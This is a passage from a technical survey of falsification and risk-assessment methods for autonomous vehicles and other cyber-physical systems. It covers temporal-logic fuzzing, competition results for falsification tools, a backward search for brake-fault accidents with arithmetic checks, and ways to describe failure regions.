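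They then used DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed simulator, and found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take about four and a half days, but they didn't run one for comparison. The system under test was still the simple driving model, so the experiment shows that the method can run on an industrial simulator, but not how well it would find faults in industrial driving software.

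### Fuzzing software with temporal logic

Gray-box fuzzers use feedback from the program's code, mostly to look for crashes. *Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses the same feedback to find violations of LTL formulas. Its tool is the closest software equivalent of a robustness-guided search.

One example is a file server. The standard requires the server to stop receiving data and reply with code 552 if a user exceeds their storage quota during an upload. The server breaks this rule if the quota is switched on, the user then exceeds it and the server never sends the reply. The tool, LTL-Fuzzer, turns this forbidden sequence into a small state machine that tracks how much of it has happened. It adds code to the server to report each event, and builds new inputs from earlier inputs that got further through the sequence.

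A finite run can't normally prove that the server *never* replies, so LTL-Fuzzer records the program's state. If the server returns to exactly the same state without having replied, the same inputs could make it repeat the loop forever. This assumes that the program is deterministic and that the recorded state includes everything that affects its behaviour.

Meng and colleagues wrote 50 properties based on internet standards and tested well-known programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH. They found 15 new bugs, 12 of which received numbers in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The score is much coarser than robustness because it only counts how many events of the sequence a run has completed, while robustness can show that a run came within 0.3 m of a violation. A person also has to find the places in the code where each event occurs, which took one of the researchers 20 minutes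 for the file server. If that person overlooks a place, the tool can miss a violation or report a false one.

### Comparing the tools on the same benchmarks

In most of these studies, the researchers chose their own test systems and baselines. In the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, research teams compare falsification tools on shared models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results. Each tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The teams run their own tools and submit the inputs they found, and the organizers replay these inputs where their software allows.

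FREAK, the Koopman tool from the previous section, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. The benchmarks didn't change, so the table below adds FREAK's results from Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts. All results are for inputs in a fixed format.

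| Tool | What guides the search | Car stays below speed 120 | Car stays below speed 50 if the engine turns slowly | Gaps between five cars | Magnet with a neural-network controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0 | 10 (472) | 10 (37) | 10 (277) |
| ATheNA | Robustness and an engineer's score | 0 | 9 (294) | 10 (92) | 10 (53) |
| ForeSee | Robustness of selected parts of the formula | 8 (473) | 10 (252) | 10 (52) | 10 (127) |
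| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (53) | 10 (4.5) | – |
| GLLMPro | A language model | 10 (1) | 9 (317) | 7 (251) | 10 (158) |
| ARIsTEO | A linear surrogate | 0 | 4 (982) | 10 (33) | 10 (129) |
| FREAK | A Koopman surrogate | 10 (4.5) | 10 (17) | 10 (48) | 10 (37) |

The last two tools learn a model of the system, and the others don't. FREAK's model cut the simulations needed for the second requirement to 17, compared with 472 for random search. ARIsTEO also had a model but did worse than random search on that requirement. FREAK did worse than random search on a rule about how long the car stays in fourth gear, taking 103 simulations on average compared with 48. A model that suits the system can save most of the simulations, but a search with a model doesn't always beat one without.

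The second requirement combines engine speed, in thousands of revolutions per minute, with road speed. These mixed units, a problem discussed in the section on temporal logic, may explain some of ARIsTEO's difficulty. ForeSee avoids comparing the two numbers directly.

The averages leave out failed attempts, which makes tools that succeed only on the easier attempts look better than they are. They also count simulations rather than computing time, which is the right measure for the satellite model, where each run takes 84 minutes. But if a simulation takes a fraction of a second, random search may finish before another tool has fitted its model. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner in either year.

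The first requirement illustrates how much it matters where knowledge enters the search. ATheNA's engineers gave it a score that rewards high throttle and little braking, presumably the way to break a speed limit, but it found no violation in ten attempts. GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to propose inputs directly, and its first simulation violated the limit in every attempt. GPT-5 is given the signal names, so it probably just proposed full throttle. Its training data may also have included these benchmarks, which have been public for years. On the five cars, where the answer is less obvious, GLLMPro found no violation in three of ten attempts, while random search always found one.

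ATheNA's engineers wrote the scores for its other hints by reverse-engineering the models, although the rules discourage configurations that add knowledge about the solutions. For a requirement about first gear, the score favors throttle values close to 35%, 0% and 50% and ignores robustness. Even with this hint, ATheNA needed 86 simulations on average, while random search needed about 20. When failures are fairly common, a search that moves gradually from one starting point can easily be slower than picking inputs at random.

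The organizers' checks also turned up errors. FalCAuN, a black-box checking tool, ignores some of what happens between the moments it samples, so it reported violations that the replay couldn't confirm. Part-X, which estimates what share of inputs violates a requirement, gave a 95% range of zero to zero for a requirement about second gear, although it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to violate the same requirement, which suggests a share of a little over 1%.

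Results for learned controllers are mixed. Every tool with a result in the table for the magnet's neural network found a violation in all ten attempts. But in 2026 no tool reported a violation for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, a benchmark from Yaghoubi and Fainekos's paper. None of the entrants follows gradients through the controller as their method does, so it would be useful to try their method again on this benchmark. The 2025 organizers added five synthetic models made from recurrent networks, and no tool found a violation for the second of them in 2025 or 2026. Its creators trained it on runs that satisfy the requirement, so it may have no violation to find.

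### Finding the same failure again

After its first 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer ran for another 180 and found 46 more violations, all variants of the five types it had already found. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had found every type of violation. The two baselines support this, since neither found a sixth type. But all three methods used the same two roads and the same few manoeuvres, so the result doesn't show whether adding pedestrians, for example, would produce new types. The score may also have kept leading AV-Fuzzer back to the same parts of the search space.

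For example, suppose the braking car's obstacle detector switches off below 2 m/s, so that the car rolls into the obstacle at walking pace. At 3 m/s with full brakes, the robustness is 37.4, higher than for any proposal in the first table. The heuristic therefore steers the search away from low speeds, even though it is correct about braking. The search will find crash after crash at 18 m/s or more but miss the faulty detector.

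A long list of near-identical failures is the usual warning sign. GLLMPro makes this easier to spot by recording which earlier test each proposal builds on, so a tester can see whether it was exploring or just refining one idea. Testers have several ways to respond:

- **Restart somewhere else.** When AV-Fuzzer's score stops improving, it generates 1,000 random scenarios and continues from those whose planned vehicle paths differ most from anything it has tried. It can compare the paths without running any simulations.
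- **Reward differences.** The tester can add a term to the score that favours scenarios far from earlier failures. This requires deciding how large a change in speed counts as much as a change in braking, and two scenarios can be far apart and still fail for the same reason.
- **Spend part of the budget on random scenarios.** If speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m/s, a tenth of them fall below 2 m/s, and 30 random runs have a 96% chance of including at least one.

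Random runs are a poor way to find rare failures, as AV-Fuzzer's baseline shows, but the heuristic doesn't bias them. If they find a type of failure that the guided search missed, the tester knows that the score needs changing.

Starting in a crude simulator that takes little compute creates a similar bias, because the search concentrates on failures that resemble those found there. Koren and colleagues note that this does little harm if the aim is to find one instructive failure, but it could lead to seriously underestimating how often the system fails. More generally, the share of failures in a guided search isn't the system's failure rate, because the search steers toward failures, as AV-Fuzzer did when it found 13 violations in about 330 simulations.

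## Tracing backward from an accident with the backtracking process algorithm

Some accidents happen only when a rare fault coincides with a dangerous situation. If a car's brakes fail once in five million hours, a forward search that leaves the fault to chance will almost never produce a brake failure. A tester can force the fault, but then has to choose when it happens and what the car is doing at the time.

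The backtracking process algorithm (BPA) starts from the accident, called the top event. It lists the situations that could lead to the accident in one short time step, then the situations that could lead to those, and so on. It calculates a probability for each path and drops those too unlikely to matter.

The tester first runs the simulator forward for one step from every part of the range of interest and stores where each run ends. The algorithm then searches these results in reverse, so the simulator itself never has to run backward.

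### From process plants to vehicles

The stored results form a cell-to-cell map, an idea Hsu introduced in 1980 in *A Theory of Cell-to-Cell Mapping Dynamical Systems*. Hsu argued that because measurements and computer calculations are not perfectly accurate, we can treat a quantity such as speed only as a collection of very small intervals, not as a continuous line of points. Cell-to-cell mapping divides every variable into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and the map records which cells lead to which.

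Engineers first used such maps to study failures in process plants, where controllers regulate quantities such as pressure, temperature and liquid level. *Computer-Assisted Markov Failure Modeling of Process Control Systems* (Aldemir, 1987) proposed a dynamic description of how a plant operates, instead of the static one that existing computer tools relied on. According to Hejase and colleagues, Aldemir extended Hsu's map to include component failures and treated it as a Markov process, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. By 2006, engineers were applying the technique to the digital control systems of nuclear reactors.

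Searching the map backward was harder. Yang and Aldemir (2016) introduced the backtracking algorithm in *An algorithm for the computationally efficient deductive implementation...* and demonstrated it on a level control system. They say that it lets engineers check the fidelity of the physical model in stages without using more memory. The survey *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) says instead that the algorithm *increases* the model's fidelity, which no search can do. If the simulator's stopping distances are wrong, they will be wrong in every path the algorithm finds.

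Hejase and colleagues applied the algorithm to drones in 2017, as part of a NASA programme, and to cars in 2018.

### How the algorithm works

The method assumes that a component can change its condition only at the end of a time step, so brakes that work at the start of a step keep working until it ends. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which is why the drone study in the section on hazards needed a variable for the time since the link failed.

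The steps below use the brake study by Hejase and colleagues, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle.

1. The tester divides each variable into intervals. The study has five speed intervals of 4 m/s and 150 position intervals of 4 m, which gives 750 cells.
2. The tester lists the conditions of each component that can fail. The three brake conditions (full, half or quarter force) turn the 750 cells into 2,250 combinations.
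3. From each combination, the simulator runs several starting points, spread across the cell, for one time step of two-thirds of a second. The share of points that end in a particular cell is the probability of moving there, written g.
4. The tester supplies the probability h that the component ends the step in a particular condition, using failure records or expert opinion.
5. The search finds every combination that can reach the top event in one step, then every combination that can reach one of those. It finishes all the paths of one length before it starts on longer ones, which makes it a breadth-first search.
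6. At each step, the search multiplies the probabilities along the path. If the product falls below a chosen cut-off, it drops the path. This is safe for that path because multiplying by further probabilities can't raise the product again.

In symbols, the probability of a single step is

q(j, n | j′, n′) = h(n | n′, j′ → j) × g(j | j′, n′)

where j′ and n′ are the old cell and component condition, and j and n are the new ones. The motion g depends on the old condition n′ because the component changes only at the end of the step. If the brakes fail during a step, the car still brakes normally until the next one begins.

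### Why inverting the matrix fails

The probabilities q can also go into a large matrix, Q. If P(k) lists the probability of each combination at step k, then

P(k+1) = Q · P(k)

gives the probabilities one step later. The obvious way to go backward is to solve this equation for P(k), which Hejase and colleagues write as

P(k) = (QᵀQ)⁻¹ Qᵀ P(k+1)

They point out that the matrix QᵀQ may have no inverse. This happens, for example, if two combinations lead to the same results. A car that is 2 m from an obstacle at 18 m/s crashes within one step whether its brakes deliver half or quarter force. If we know only that it crashed, we can't calculate from Q which brakes it had.

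Even when Q has an inverse, the inverse can give a meaningless answer. Suppose a car in state A stays there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to B, while a car in B stays there with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to A. If the car is now in B, the inverse gives a probability of 1.29 that it was in B one step ago, and −0.29 that it was in A. The real answer also depends on how likely the car was to be in each state one step ago, before we know where it is now, and Q doesn't contain that information.

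The backtracking algorithm avoids the problem by listing all the situations that can lead to the accident and, for each one, giving the probability of following a particular path from there. It doesn't calculate how likely each earlier situation was.

The algorithm also saves memory. For the brake study, Q has 2,250² entries, or about five million. The algorithm stores only the sampled points and where each one ended up, which is 18,000 states if there are four points per combination. (Hejase and colleagues' formula gives a much smaller number because it adds the number of cells to the number of brake conditions. It should presumably multiply them, since each brake condition needs its own simulations.) But most entries of Q are zero, and standard software can avoid storing those too.

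### The brake study

The stationary vehicle is 500 m down a road with a speed limit of 15 m/s. Under the original rule, the car brakes gently, at 0.3 g, when it is less than 20 m from the vehicle, and hard, at 0.8 g, when it is less than 10 m away. Hejase and colleagues chose 20 m because the car covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds at the speed limit. They searched two steps back from the collision, also about 1.3 seconds, and dropped paths with a probability below 10⁻⁸.

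One of the paths they found goes like this:

- The car is travelling at 12 to 16 m/s, 12 to 16 m from the obstacle, with healthy brakes.
- One step later it is travelling at 8 to 12 m/s, 4 to 8 m from the obstacle, and its brakes have dropped to half force. The probability of this step is 2 × 10⁻⁷.
- One step after that, it has crashed. The probability of this step is 0.5.

These ranges follow from the study's input table. For the same path, the study's text gives the car a speed of 20 to 25 m/s after the first step, although the table limits speed to 20 m/s.

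Hejase and colleagues observed that the car hit the obstacle whenever the brakes failed. They therefore made the car start braking earlier, gently from 30 m and hard from 15 m, and ran the search again with three steps instead of two. This time the search found no path with a probability above the cut-off. They concluded that the new rule keeps the risk acceptable even if the brakes fail in the ways they assumed.

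### Checking the brake study

None of the arithmetic in this check comes from the study. It assumes a much simpler car than the one in the study's simulator, one that travels in a straight line and brakes at exactly the stated rate without delay.

The path itself agrees well with simulation. The table shows the results of simulating one step under the original rule from four points in each of the path's two cells.

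| Brakes | Starting speed (m/s) | Starting distance (m) | After two-thirds of a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | 13 | 8.9 m/s, 5.4 m away |
| Full | 13 | 15 | 9.7 m/s, 7.2 m away |
| Full | 15 | 13 | 10.8 m/s, 4.2 m away |
| Full | 15 | 15 | 11.5 m/s, 5.9 m away |
| Half | 9 | 5 | Crash |
| Half | 9 | 7 | 6.4 m/s, 1.9 m away |
| Half | 11 | 5 | Crash |
| Half | 11 | 7 | 8.4 m/s, 0.5 m away |

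All four points from the first cell reach the second, so g = 1 and the step has the same probability as the fault, 2 × 10⁻⁷. Two of the four points from the second cell crash, so g = 0.5. Both figures match the study's.

However, the 0.5 is only the probability of a crash during that one step. The other two cars can't stop either. At 6.4 m/s with half brakes, a car needs 5.2 m to stop and has only 1.9 m left. Every car in the second cell will crash, because even one at 8 m/s and 8 m away needs 8.2 m. The other two cars crash a step later, and a search that goes back only two steps leaves those crashes out.

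The fault probability has a more serious problem. As the section on hazards explains, the study apparently uses an hourly rate instead of the probability per step, which is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Hejase and colleagues use the probabilities to rank scenarios. Both types of fault have the same rate, so the error doesn't change the order of the paths on which the brakes fail, and the ranking still works for comparing one fault with another.

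The corrected figure changes the comparison with the cut-off. The path above now has a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, so the search would have dropped it and others like it, and the original rule would have passed as far as new faults are concerned. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless the tester has checked that the same search and cut-off can detect a known bad design.

### Does the new braking rule work?

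The stopping formula gives the highest speed at which the simple car can reach the start of the braking zone and still stop in time.

| Brakes | Original rule (20 m and 10 m) | New rule (30 m and 15 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.7 m/s | 18.0 m/s |
| Half | 10.4 m/s | 12.7 m/s |
| Quarter | 7.3 m/s | 9.0 m/s |

The new rule is clearly better, but a car that reaches the zone at the speed limit with half brakes still crashes. For the clean result to mean that the car is safe, the car must have slowed down before it gets within 30 m. This is plausible, because its controller starts adjusting to the vehicle ahead from 100 m away, but the study doesn't report the car's speed at 30 m.

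The three-step limit is another possible explanation. Hejase and colleagues chose it because a car at the speed limit covers 30 m in two seconds, but a braking car takes longer. A car that enters the zone at 15 m/s and applies half brakes from the start hits the obstacle after about 2.5 seconds, at 7.9 m/s. A search that goes back only two seconds can't trace that crash to the edge of the zone.

It is also unclear which starting cells the search covered. The map includes a car 2 m from the obstacle at 18 m/s, which will crash even with perfect brakes. A search of every cell would therefore have found at least one path to a crash, but this one found none. The starting cell of the path above is a less extreme example. Under the new rule, the four-point calculation still gives a path from there to a crash, and its probability, 5 × 10⁻⁸ with the study's own fault figure, is above the cut-off.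 Perhaps the search excluded this cell because a healthy car that follows the new rule never enters it, but the study doesn't state this.

The tester could settle most of this with a few forward runs in the study's own simulator. Two runs would start 100 m from the obstacle, one with half brakes and one with quarter brakes, and two more would repeat these with the fault occurring later in the approach. If the car stops every time, the new rule handles these faults at that starting speed, whatever the probabilities are.

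### Drones, pedestrians and rovers

The drone study has a much coarser map. It divides altitude and distance into 8 × 4 intervals. Combined with three intervals for the time since the drone lost its link and three link conditions, this makes 288 combinations. Each time step lasts 100 seconds.

In Hejase and colleagues' example, the drone starts with a lost but recoverable link. The link recovers in the next step, then fails permanently in the step after that, and the drone ends up outside its flight plan. The probability of this sequence is about 0.0084 given that the drone starts with the recoverable loss, so it isn't the share of all flights that end this way. If the drone were in that starting situation on one flight in a thousand, the sequence would happen on about one flight in 120,000.

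The 100-second step also limits what the search can find. At 40 to 60 m/s, the drone covers 4 to 6 km per step. A link that drops out and recovers within one step doesn't appear on the map, even if the drone's emergency software reacts to it. The first assumption is much easier to accept for brakes and steps of two-thirds of a second.

For a drone that collects ice and then has to land, Hejase and colleagues used a different time step in each phase of the flight. Their slides show one complete path:

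| Phase | Steps | Length of each step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 3 | 100 s | 300 s |
| Initial descent | 9 | 60 s | 540 s |
| Final descent | 3 | 12 s | 36 s |
| Flare, just before touchdown | 5 | 5 s | 25 s |

The path begins with the drone cruising in severe weather with 20 to 40% icing. Within 200 seconds the icing rises to 80 to 100%, and 901 seconds after the start the drone touches down in an undesirable condition. The search began with the flare, because the landing fails there, and worked back through the earlier phases. Using the flare's five-second steps throughout would have taken about 180 steps instead of 20.

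A backward search seems most useful for this kind of accident. The cause comes about ten minutes before the drone begins its final descent, so an engineer who studied only the landing could easily miss it. However, the paths have to match where two phases meet. If one team divides icing into five levels and another uses two, someone has to translate between them, and a mistake in the translation could break a real path or create a false one.

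*A Methodology for Model-Based Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Systems* later applied the method beyond hardware faults, to the hidden pedestrian case described in the section on hazards, where one risk was misclassification. A brake supplier can estimate a fault rate from parts that failed in service, but it's much harder to estimate how often software will mistake a pedestrian for something else, because that depends on the light, the distance and what the pedestrian is wearing. Mistakes may also persist from one moment to the next, so analysts would need to add variables that track them to satisfy the assumption that history doesn't matter.

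A 2021 conference paper by Capito, Redmill and Özgüner, listed by the American Nuclear Society, combines backtracking with dividing the system into parts. Capito also co-wrote the 2021 letter by Weng and colleagues that proposed a data-driven alternative to such methods.

*SafeMAP*, by Hejase and Banerjee at NASA, uses the same kind of map to plan routes for four rovers exploring a square area. The search runs forward from the starting position and looks for plans that cover the area with little risk of a motor fault. The best plan covers all 25 sections in 800 seconds, with a 90% chance that no motor degrades. The fault probabilities are arbitrary, so the 90% figure is not evidence about real rovers, but the study shows how quickly the map grows.

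### How the map grows

Each rover in the NASA study has two position variables with five intervals each, and three possible actions. For four rovers, this gives 5⁸ × 3⁴ = 31,640,625 combinations, even though the map is only a five-by-five grid. Hejase and Banerjee left out the condition of the motors. Including two conditions for each motor would have raised the total to about 506 million.

The brake study has only 2,250 combinations because it gives four of its six variables only one interval each. With five intervals for each of those four, it would have 1.4 million. Yang and Aldemir say their algorithm scales to larger systems, but Hejase and Banerjee call "computational explosions" inevitable when planning for several vehicles.

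To keep the problem manageable, they limited the search to 50 paths at each step. Lowering the limit to 20 made the search faster, but it found 13 plans that covered the whole area in 900 seconds, down from 18. They warn that strict limits favour plans that do well early on, even if others would do better by the end. A search for accidents can have a similar problem, because an accident that begins with an unlikely event may be dropped before the search reaches the steps that make it interesting.

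For vehicles, Hejase and colleagues suggest using larger cells and simulating more points in each to compensate. They also suggest starting with a high cut-off, fixing the worst scenarios and then lowering it. Lowering the cut-off gradually is sensible because it lets engineers work on the most likely accidents first, but using larger cells is more of a problem.

### Paths that can't happen

Suppose a car rolls towards an obstacle at a steady 1 m/s and is 4 to 8 m away. In two steps of two-thirds of a second each, it travels 1.3 m, so it can't reach the obstacle. But on a map with 4 m cells, the car has a one-in-six chance of moving to the next cell in the first step, because a sixth of the points in its cell are close enough to the boundary. On the map, it could then be anywhere in the new cell, so it has another one-in-six chance of covering the last 4 m in the second step. The map therefore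 contains a path to a collision with a probability of 1/36, or nearly 3%.

Simulating more points per cell gives a more accurate estimate of the one-in-six chance but doesn't remove the false path. The false path disappears with 1 m cells, because the car can cross at most one boundary in each step, but the map then needs four times as many position intervals.

We can easily check each path by replaying it as one continuous simulation instead of restarting from new points at every step. The path in the brake study passes this test. If we simulate the four cars in the first cell continuously and give them half brakes after the first step, two crash in the second step and the others soon afterwards.

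Althoff and Mergel, in *Comparison of Markov Chain Abstraction and Monte Carlo Simulation*, measured how much error the cells introduce. They predicted where a car would be after five seconds, using either a cell map or 10,000 complete simulations with random starting points and accelerations. They compared both with a reference based on ten million simulations. The errors in the table are weighted sums of differences in probability, so smaller is better, and they can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

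| Method | Error in position with 5 m cells | Error in position with 1.25 m cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cell map | 1.09 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 simulations (average of 100 attempts) | 0.13 | 0.068 |

The cell map was about eight times worse with large cells and twice as good with small ones. The small cells also divided speed more finely, so there were 16 times as many of them. Once built, the finer map took 0.42 seconds to make its prediction. The simulations took 0.58 seconds when a formula could replace the step-by-step calculation, and 3.44 seconds when it couldn't.

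The brake study's cells measure 4 m by 4 m/s, much closer to the large cells of 5 m by 2 m/s. But the study links only two or three steps, while Althoff and Mergel linked ten, so errors have less time to build up.

### Would ordinary simulation do better?

Althoff and Mergel also compared how well the two methods estimate the probability of a crash. In their scenario, a car travels at a constant 20 m/s behind another that starts 20 to 25 m ahead at 15 to 17 m/s. Even 100 random simulations gave a very accurate answer, in as little as 0.07 seconds. The map with small cells took at least 0.69 seconds, and the one with large cells was much less accurate. They conclude that random simulation is clearly better for this purpose.

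The result doesn't apply directly to rare faults. Crashes are common in the scenario tested, so 100 simulations contain many of them. If a crash requires a fault with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per step, even a billion simulations would probably contain none.

But in the brake study, the accident is rare only because the fault is rare, and the tester already has a figure for the fault's probability. The tester could force the fault at a chosen moment, run a few hundred ordinary simulations to measure how often the car crashes, and multiply that rate by the fault's probability. With two types of fault and a few moments to try, this would take far fewer runs than most of the searches in the previous section, and there would be no cells to distort the result.

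I think this would be the better method for a single component that fails once. Backtracking becomes more attractive when several components can fail and recover in different orders, as with the drone's link, because the number of sequences to try by hand grows quickly and backtracking can discard most of them early. The map also covers many starting situations at once, whereas a tester running complete simulations has to choose which ones to try.

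### What the sampled points miss

The number of points per cell limits how rare a motion the map can represent. With four points, the smallest probability other than zero is 25%. Suppose a car skids and hits the obstacle from only 1% of a cell. Four random points have a 96% chance of missing this part, and even 100 have a 37% chance. If they miss it, the search will not include this path, even though its cut-off of 10⁻⁸ allows events a million times rarer. The search can still include rare faults, because the tester enters their probabilities directly.

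Simulating more points, as Hejase and colleagues suggest, helps with this problem. With 100 points for each of the 2,250 combinations, the brake study would need 225,000 runs of two-thirds of a second, or about 42 hours of simulated driving. That may be practical for a fast simulator but not for a detailed one.

For some systems, testers can build the map without sampling. Althoff and Mergel describe a version that calculates every cell the vehicle could reach from a given cell. Its probabilities are less accurate, but the map includes every possible movement of the original model, so a crash probability of zero guarantees that the vehicle cannot crash in that model. With sampled points, a zero means only that none of the simulated cars crashed.

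### From a path to a risk

Each path probability assumes that the system is already in the starting cell. To find how much a path contributes to the overall risk, the tester must multiply the path probability by the probability of being in that cell, which the algorithm doesn't provide.

The brake faults in the study are permanent, so a fault from earlier in the day is as dangerous as one in the last two seconds. If a fault can go unnoticed for ten hours of driving, the chance that the car approaches the obstacle with half brakes is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 54,000 times the chance of the same fault occurring in a particular step. So paths that start with damaged brakes probably account for most of the risk, and a warning light could reduce it more than a better braking rule.

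The cut-off also applies to each path separately. A thousand paths from the same starting cell, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹, would all fall below 10⁻⁸, but their combined probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Smaller cells make this worse because they divide the same probability among more paths. A tester who refines the map to remove false paths should therefore lower the cut-off too, or at least add up the probabilities of the paths the search drops.

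Someone also has to choose the intervals, time step, search depth, fault probabilities and cut-off. Letting different experts set up different phases, as in the icing study, makes each person's task easier, but the mistakes in the brake study involved only one phase and one component. Someone has to check how the choices fit together, such as by converting a rate from hours to steps and comparing the search depth with the time a damaged car takes to crash. These checks don't require a specialist in every part of the vehicle.

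## Describing the failure region from the failures found

A search for failures produces a list of crashes, but an engineer also needs to know what the crashes have in common. A good description of the failure region helps the engineer predict whether an untested scenario will fail and decide what to change.

Suppose the braking car has half its braking power, and a search has found two crashes, one at 8 m/s from 5 m and one at 20 m/s from 50 m. The smallest box that contains both covers speeds from 8 to 20 m/s and distances from 5 to 50 m. This box also includes a car travelling at 8 m/s from 50 m away, which stops after 8.2 m. The list of crashes doesn't reveal this error because it contains no runs in which the car stopped. We can infer from physics that the car would also crash from shorter distances or at higher speeds, but we need safe runs to find where the failure region ends.

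### Precision and recall on a test grid

Pairing ten speeds (2, 4, ... 20 m/s) with ten distances (5, 10, ... 50 m) gives 100 scenarios for comparing descriptions. With half brakes, 34 of them end in a crash. A description flags the scenarios it predicts will fail. Its precision is the share of flagged scenarios that do fail, and its recall is the share of all failures that it flags.

| Description | Flagged | False alarms | Missed failures | Precision | Recall |
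|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at least 8, distance at most 50 | 70 | 36 | 0 | 49% | 100% |
| Speed at least 14, distance at most 20 | 16 | 0 | 18 | 100% | 47% |
| Speed at least 14, distance at most 40 | 32 | 6 | 8 | 81% | 76% |
| Speed at least 16, distance at most 40; *or* speed at least 10, distance at most 15 | 33 | 3 | 4 | 91% | 88% |
| v² > 7.85 · d | 34 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The best single rule with a minimum speed and a maximum distance makes 14 errors on this grid. Two rules together make seven errors, and eliminating all errors takes seven rules. A finer grid would need more rules, because they approximate a curve with a staircase.

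Engineers can remember and debate two rules more easily than a list of 50. A short description can also be accurate. The formula in the last row is both short and exact because someone knew that stopping distance depends on the square of the speed.

The right balance between precision and recall also depends on the purpose. An engineer reproducing a bug needs precision, so the second row is fine. Someone deciding where the car may drive needs recall, because a missed failure means allowing the car into a situation where it will crash.

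### Fitting a boundary

When nobody knows the formula, a tester can fit a surface between the crashes and the safe runs. *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) does this for an automated car driving between two human-driven ones. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the scenarios vary how hard it brakes, how far ahead it is and the starting speed shared by all three cars. With 40 values for each, there are 64,000 scenarios.

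They scored each run by the lowest time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to hit each other if they kept their current speeds. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the scenarios into 64 blocks and simulate 640 scenarios, spread evenly over the blocks.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the score. Simulate another 640 scenarios, taking more from blocks where the network predicts badly or the scores vary widely, and retrain. Wang and colleagues stopped after four rounds, or 2,560 runs, because further rounds barely reduced the error.
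3. Start from 640 random scenarios and follow the network's gradient towards lower scores. Record where the predicted score reaches zero, meaning a collision.
4. Fit a cubic surface with ten coefficients through those points. For each gap and each level of braking, it gives the speed at which collisions begin.

They then compared the surface with simulations of all 64,000 scenarios. It flagged 97.42% of the collisions and 0.29% of the safe scenarios.

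The first figure is the recall. Precision depends on both figures and on how common collisions are. If 10% of scenarios end in a collision, these rates give a precision of about 97%. If only 1% do, precision falls to 77%, and at 0.1% three out of four flagged scenarios are safe. A boundary that works well on a grid with many emergencies could therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic.

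The surface also has only one critical speed for each gap and level of braking. It couldn't represent the car in the forward search section, whose obstacle detector switches off below 2 m/s, because that car crashes at low and high speeds but not in between. The score covers collisions with the car behind as well as the one in front, so the surface doesn't show which kind of collision to prevent.

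Still, a boundary can show an engineer where to look. Wang and colleagues repeated the process with a second driving model and found it safe in fewer scenarios. To find out why, they examined its behaviour in the scenarios that only the first model handled. The second model had kept following normally until both the gap and the speed difference crossed their thresholds, and by then it was too late.

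### Dividing the scenarios into boxes

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes the region with boxes instead of a single surface. Its tool, the one entered in the falsification competition described earlier, starts with one box containing every allowed input and repeats the following steps.

1. Run the system at points in each undecided box. Some are spread out, and the rest are where the tool expects low robustness.
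2. Fit a separate Gaussian process in each box. This gives a predicted robustness at every point and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
3. If even the highest plausible robustness in the box is negative, label the box "violating". If even the lowest is positive, label it "satisfying".
4. Cut each undecided box in half and continue until the runs are used up, every box has a label or the remaining boxes are too small to cut.

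The tool also keeps sampling the labelled boxes, especially where failure seems most likely, and withdraws a label that no longer fits. Because each box has its own model, the method can handle sudden jumps in robustness and failure regions that are split into several pieces.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on a simulated F-16 fighter whose autopilot has to avoid hitting the ground for 15 seconds. They varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and repeated each search 50 times with 5,000 runs per search.

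| Starting altitude (feet) | Searches that found a crash (Part-X) | Searches that found a crash (random) | Share of inputs that crash, as estimated by Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 in a million |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 in a million |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 in a million |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 in a million |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 in a million |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is probably better for Part-X than it looks, because each random search seems to have had 250,000 runs, 50 times as many as Part-X. The paper doesn't make clear whether 250,000 is the number per search or the total. If it were the total, 15 successful searches at 2,338 feet would imply a crash rate at least 25 times the paper's own estimate from random sampling, which is 2.3 in a million.

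At 2,338.5 feet, Part-X found no crash but gave a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of 8.8 in a million. This is more useful than an ordinary falsification tool's report that it found nothing, because the engineer can decide whether 8.8 in a million is acceptable or do more runs in the boxes that look most dangerous.

The paper's conclusion wrongly interprets the estimated share as the probability that a failing input exists. At 2,300 feet, failing inputs certainly exist, yet the share is only 0.07%. The share would equal the failure rate in service only if the aircraft were equally likely to start at every combination of angles in the test.

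The mathematical guarantee depends on the Gaussian processes modelling the robustness well. The proof assumes that their settings are known in advance, but the tool has to estimate some of them from the data. In one competition result, Part-X found violations in every attempt but still gave a range of zero to zero, so its limits can be wrong in practice.

Boxes can also overstate the size of the failure region. On one standard test function, the violating and undecided boxes covered an area of 1.18, while the true region covered about 0.30. An engineer who treated all those boxes as dangerous would have a precision of at most about 26%. The Gaussian processes estimated the area much better, at 0.304, but they are harder for an engineer to read than a list of boxes.

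### Learning a rule in temporal logic

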